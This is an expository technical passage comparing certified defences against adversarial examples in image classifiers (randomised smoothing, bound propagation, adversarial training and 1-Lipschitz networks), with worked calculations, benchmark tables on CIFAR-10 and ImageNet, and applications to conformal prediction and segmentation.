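Besides 1-Lipschitz networks, the main defences against adversarial examples are randomised smoothing, bound propagation and adversarial training. Smoothing and bound propagation also give certificates, but smoothing needs thousands of network evaluations per image, and bound propagation works best for a different norm. Adversarial training gives no certificate, although it produces the networks that best withstand known attacks.

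### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier from any existing one, called the base classifier. The new classifier makes many copies of an image, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value in each copy, and returns the class that the base classifier predicts most often. The method uses only the base classifier's predictions, so the base can be any network, including a transformer.

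Suppose that over infinitely many copies the winning class would get a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up a share p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no change shorter than

(σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 means that a standard normal variable is below 1.28 with a probability of 90%. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.125 × 2.56 = 0.32, more than twice 36/255.

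This radius is a Lipschitz certificate, as Brau and colleagues point out. Let p(x) be the share of votes for one class at x. The slope of p in a direction u is the average of u·δ over the noise vectors δ that produce a vote for the class, counting all other vectors as zero, divided by σ². For a given p, this slope is largest when the vectors that produce a vote for the class are those that point furthest along u, which means the base classifier's boundary is flat and perpendicular to u. Its maximum is φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the normal density. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so by the chain rule Φ⁻¹(p(x)) changes at a rate of at most 1/σ.

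Each score σΦ⁻¹(p) is therefore 1-Lipschitz, and the certified radius is half the margin between the top two scores, as for any network that constrains each score separately. But in randomised smoothing the constraint comes from the noise, so it holds however steep the base classifier is.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it from a finite number of copies. If the network assigns 9,000 of 10,000 copies to the winning class, p_A is at least about 0.89 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius in the example falls from 0.32 to 0.31. Even if it assigns all 10,000 to that class, we can only conclude that p_A is at least 0.9993, which limits the radius to 3.2σ. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) shows this effect on MNIST. With σ = 0.25, plain smoothing certified 69.0% of the pictures at radius 0.75 and none at radius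 1. With σ = 0.5, it certified 23.8% at 1.5 and none at 1.75.

The guarantee is also probabilistic. Hu and colleagues note that smoothing methods typically keep the rate of false certificates below 0.1%, but consider even this too high for security-critical use. When the votes are unanimous, however, doubling the number of copies reduces the permitted failure rate from one in a thousand to one in a million at the same radius. Raising the maximum radius from 3.2σ to 4σ takes about 22 times as many copies.

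More noise also raises the limit, but it makes the copies harder to classify. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.25 typically has a length of about 14, more than the average distance from a picture to the nearest picture of another class. The base classifier can still classify the copies because the noise points in a random direction, but it usually has to be trained to do so. On MNIST at radius 0.75, adversarial training of the base classifier raised certified accuracy from 69.0% to 79.6%, and a training method that rewards consistent votes raised it to 96.0%.

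Alternatively, a diffusion model can remove the noise from each copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses this approach on ImageNet with a classifier that is 88.6% accurate on clean images. It also tries giving each noisy copy the majority label from five separate denoisings. This increased certified accuracy, because it brings the votes on easy images closer to unanimous, but it reduced ordinary accuracy.

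Smoothing and Lipschitz constraints can be combined. The standard smoothing radius allows for a base classifier that switches abruptly between classes at a flat boundary, but a Lipschitz network's scores can't change that abruptly. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses this limit to derive a larger radius and tests it on a smoothed Lipschitz network for CIFAR-10. The resulting certified accuracy was closer to the accuracy under attack, though the paper presents these figures as approximations, not exact guarantees.

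### Bound propagation and certified training

Bound propagation calculates the range of values each neuron can take when the input varies within a given set. Its simplest form, interval bound propagation (IBP), gives every neuron a lower and an upper bound.

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one score:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), score = h₁ − h₂.

At the input (0.6, 0.4), the score is 0.8. If each coordinate can change by up to 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. Then h₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and h₂ between 0 and 0.4. The score is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so its sign can't change.

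The true minimum is 0.6. IBP combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, but these can't occur together because the first requires a small x₁ and the second a large x₁. Such errors accumulate over the layers of a deep network.

CROWN and similar methods reduce the error by bounding each neuron with a linear function of the inputs, so that terms from shared inputs can cancel. If a neuron's input z is always positive, ReLU has no effect and the linear function is exact. If z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, ReLU(z) lies on or below the line u(z − l)/(u − l).

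Suppose each input can now change by 0.25. The input to h₂ lies between −0.3 and 0.7, so h₂ is at most 0.7(x₁ − x₂) + 0.21, and the score is at least

0.3x₁ + 1.7x₂ − 0.21.

The linear lower bound has a minimum of 0.15, at x₁ = 0.35 and x₂ = 0.15, which certifies the prediction. IBP gives a lower bound of −0.2, which does not certify it. In this example, IBP can certify changes of up to 0.2 per input and the linear bounds can certify changes of up to 0.3, while the prediction is safe for changes of up to 0.4.

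These methods suit changes measured in the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change in any one colour value. The set of images within a given ℓ∞ distance is a box, with an independent interval for each value, so IBP starts from exactly the set of images available to the attacker. To cover a Euclidean ball of radius ε on CIFAR-10, IBP has to start from a box whose corners are at a Euclidean distance of 55ε from the image.

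IBP needs only about two matrix products per layer, one for the centres of the intervals and one for their widths. Tighter bounds take much longer to compute. In *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) note that the computation needed for verification grows quadratically with the number of neurons and layers. They trained a special network for CIFAR-10 so that CROWN would run efficiently, and could not apply the method to ImageNet.

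For an ordinary network, the bounds from bound propagation are usually too loose to be useful. Certified training therefore computes the loss from the bounds, which pushes the network towards weights that give tight bounds. SABR, a later variant, propagates a smaller box around an adversarial example instead of the whole allowed set. STAPS combines this smaller box with an attack on the later layers. Both overestimate the worst-case loss less during training, but a verifier then has to prove robustness over the full set.

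Lai and colleagues list results for CIFAR-10 in the ℓ∞ norm.

| Method | Radius | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAPS | 2/255 | 79.8% | 65.9% | 62.7% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 79.5% | 65.8% | 62.6% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 52.0% | 35.7% | 35.3% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 48.9% | 35.4% | 35.3% |

At radius 8/255, these networks' certified accuracy is almost equal to their accuracy under attack, so better verification could add very little. However, training for such tight bounds reduces ordinary accuracy by nearly half.

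These ℓ∞ figures aren't directly comparable with Euclidean ones. A Euclidean radius of 36/255 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.65/255, because small changes to all 3,072 values add up to a large Euclidean distance. Conversely, an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 guarantees a Euclidean radius of only 2/255, because an attacker may concentrate the whole change in one value.

A rough comparison is possible at one radius, however. The 1-Lipschitz network BRONet has a certified robust accuracy of 42.5% at a Euclidean radius of 108/255. A certificate at that radius also covers ℓ∞ changes of up to 1.95/255. STAPS certifies 62.7% at almost the same ℓ∞ radius. Yet under ℓ∞ attacks of size 2/255, BRONet was 68.8% accurate, compared with 65.9% for STAPS. BRONet therefore appears to be about as robust to these changes as STAPS, but its Euclidean certificate can't prove it. BRONet is not robust to attacks of size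 8/255, which reduce its accuracy to 21.0%.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training aims to minimise the largest loss within a ball around each training image, averaged over all the images. Finding the largest loss exactly is infeasible, so an attack searches for a large one. Training then minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as Brau and colleagues explain. Even if this bound reaches zero, a better attack may find an image with a high loss. Certified training minimises an upper bound instead, so a low value proves robustness on the training images.

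An adversarially trained network runs as fast as an ordinary one but takes longer to train. Each step of the attack needs a forward and a backward pass, so training with a ten-step attack takes about eleven times as long.

Bartoldson and colleagues used adversarial training to reach 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, which Brau and colleagues give as the best result. The best certified accuracy in the table above is 35.3% at the same norm and radius. Some of that gap comes from the data, because the adversarially trained network learned from 300 million generated images. Accuracy under attack is also an upper bound on a network's true robust accuracy, while certified accuracy is a lower bound.

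More computation alone is unlikely to solve the problem. Training that network took more than 10²¹ operations. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolate that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%, and that reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many.

As the eyeglasses experiment of Serrurier and colleagues showed, accuracy under attack can also depend heavily on which attack the researchers chose.

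### Guarantees and costs

The table summarises how the methods differ in use.

| Method | Guarantee | Most suitable norm | Work per image | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Lipschitz network | Deterministic | Euclidean | One evaluation | Constrained layers, often many epochs |
| Randomised smoothing | Probabilistic | Euclidean | Thousands of evaluations | Noisy images, or a pretrained denoiser and classifier |
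| Bound propagation | Deterministic | ℓ∞ | About two evaluations for IBP, many more for tighter bounds | Loss computed from the bounds |
| Adversarial training | None | Whichever the attack uses | One evaluation | An attack on every batch |

Calling these certificates deterministic assumes that the program is correct and accounts for rounding error, which is not always true. Constrained layers need not slow training much if they are implemented efficiently. Boissin and colleagues report that the orthogonal convolutions in their library slow training on ImageNet by about 10%, but that certified networks typically need longer training schedules.

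### Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Hu and colleagues compare 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 with and without images generated by a diffusion model. The table shows some of their results, with CRA at three Euclidean radii. AOL is an older network of almost-orthogonal layers.

| Network | Parameters | Generated data | Accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
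| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without generated data, the larger LipNeXt does better than the smaller one at 36/255 but worse at 72/255 and 108/255. AOL is still the best at 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute the decline in larger models to overfitting on a small data set. With generated data, the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt gains 6.0 points at 36/255 and 11.6 at 108/255.

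On ImageNet, the best LipNeXt networks have a CRA of 41.2% at 36/255 and 22.4% at radius 1. Randomised smoothing does much better. Carlini and colleagues reported in 2022 that smoothing with a diffusion denoiser certified 71% of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5. Since 36/255 is a smaller radius, their system's CRA there is at least 71%. The comparison favours smoothing in several ways. Its classifier was a transformer pretrained on additional images, whereas LipNeXt used only ImageNet. Its guarantee is probabilistic, and certifying an image takes thousands of evaluations instead of one. Hu and colleagues note that most smoothing results therefore come from at most 1,000 test images.

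Making LipNeXt larger may improve it further. In a test on 400 ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues made each layer of a 32-layer network four times as wide, which raised CRA at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Going from 32 to 128 layers at a fixed width helped less, raising CRA only from 26.2% to 26.8%.

None of the leading results comes from the hinge-KR loss: LipNeXt uses EMMA and BRONet uses logit annealing. The hinge-KR networks that Serrurier and colleagues trained on ImageNet are more accurate than LipNeXt, but this doesn't show which loss gives more robust networks, because no CRA is reported for the hinge-KR networks and they also differ from LipNeXt in architecture and size. Training one of the large architectures with each loss, tuned for the same radius, would show which loss makes it more robust.

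### The effect of more training data

The gains from generated images suggest that certified networks have too little training data. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, measured the effect of dataset size by training on subsets of CIFAR-10, with more epochs for smaller subsets so that every run used the same amount of computation. Each doubling of the data raised CRA at 36/255 by about five percentage points. Training for longer on the same data helped much less.

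A theoretical example shows why robustness can need more data than accuracy. Each input has many coordinates equal to 1 or −1, followed by one tiny coordinate equal to δ or −δ. The sign of the tiny coordinate gives the label, which is also a fixed but arbitrary function of the large coordinates. A linear classifier can always get the label right by using the tiny coordinate, but an attacker can erase that coordinate with a change of size δ.

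A robust classifier has to use the large coordinates. Since the function is arbitrary, the label for one combination of their values gives no information about the labels for the others. With 22 large coordinates there are about 4.2 million combinations, so 50,000 examples cover at most 1.2% of them. On all other inputs the classifier can only guess, so its expected robust accuracy is below 51%, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists.

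CIFAR-10 has a milder version of this problem. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the pictures vary most, leaving 2% of the variance. An ordinary network still reached 85% test accuracy on what remained, while a 1-Lipschitz network had a CRA of 9%, no better than guessing. Ordinary networks can thus learn from patterns too faint for a robust network to rely on.

The 1-Lipschitz networks had enough capacity. One with dense layers had a CRA of almost 100% on the training images, even at radius 1, but did much worse on test images. This gap supports the view that generalisation is the main obstacle at small radii.

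Generated images raise CRA less than the five-point rule implies. Adding a million of them to the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 is about 4.4 doublings, which should raise CRA by 22 points. LiResNet, an earlier 1-Lipschitz network with 83 million parameters, improved from 69.8% to 78.1%, or about two points per doubling. Prach and Lampert found that the gains shrink if the network doesn't grow with the data, and suggested that the lower quality of generated images may also contribute. In their tests, randomised smoothing kept improving with more data, although they estimated its accuracy from 1,000 noisy copies per image without a confidence correction.

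Such results also depend on more data than the generated images alone. The filter that selected these images for LiResNet had been trained on 940 million images.

### Uses for a certificate from one evaluation

A certificate that takes a single evaluation is most useful when a system has to process many images or respond quickly. One such application is conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It gives each label a score that is high when the label fits the image badly. It then scores the true labels of a separate set of calibration images and chooses a threshold that about 90% of these scores don't exceed. For a new image, the set contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

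An attack can push the true label's score above the threshold and so remove it from the set. Massena and colleagues prevent this with a 1-Lipschitz network. Their score for a label is

1 − sigmoid((f − b)/T),

where f is the network's output for that label, and b and T are constants. The sigmoid's slope is at most ¼, so a change of size ε moves the score by at most ε/(4T). Raising the threshold by this amount is enough to keep the guarantee under attack. With T = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, for example, a threshold of 0.90 becomes 0.95. The calculation needs no noisy copies and no verifier.

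The table compares their method with CAS, which uses randomised smoothing, on ImageNet at ε = 0.02 and a target of 90%.

| Method | Average set size | Sets containing the true label | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Lipschitz network | 111 | 97.4% | 0.012 seconds |
| CAS, 1,024 noisy copies | 1,000 | 100% | 7.92 seconds |

CAS returned all 1,000 labels for every image, so its output was useless. More noisy copies might have produced smaller sets, but they would also have taken longer. The 1-Lipschitz method was 660 times faster, but a set of 111 labels is still large, and the radius is only a seventh of 36/255. The sets contained the true label more often than the target required, so they were larger than necessary. The two methods also used different networks, so the difference is not due to the certificate alone.

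When smaller prediction sets matter more, one can keep the ordinary threshold and calculate how much an attack could reduce the share of sets that contain the true label. Massena and colleagues prove a bound on this share that holds for all attack sizes at once, with high probability over a separate sample of evaluation images. They also found that an earlier guarantee of this kind, by Gendler and colleagues, contained a mathematical error that a later paper repeated.

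Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, for example to outline an organ in a medical scan. A Lipschitz bound is especially informative here because one limit on the perturbation's size covers all the pixels. Suppose the scores of all pixels, taken together, are a 1-Lipschitz function of the image. Flipping the class of one pixel with a margin of 0.2 then requires a perturbation of at least 0.2/√2 ≈ 0.14. The squared score changes add up across pixels, so flipping 100 such pixels requires at least √100 × 0.14 ≈ 1.4. One evaluation therefore bounds how many pixels' classes an attack of a given size can flip.

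*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) presents Lipschitz networks as the first certified segmentation method fast enough for real-time use, and Brau and colleagues point to medical imaging as an application. The paper suggests that accounting for which part of the image each output pixel depends on could tighten the bound. It acknowledges that smoothed networks perform better when there is time to process many noisy copies of the image or run a diffusion model.
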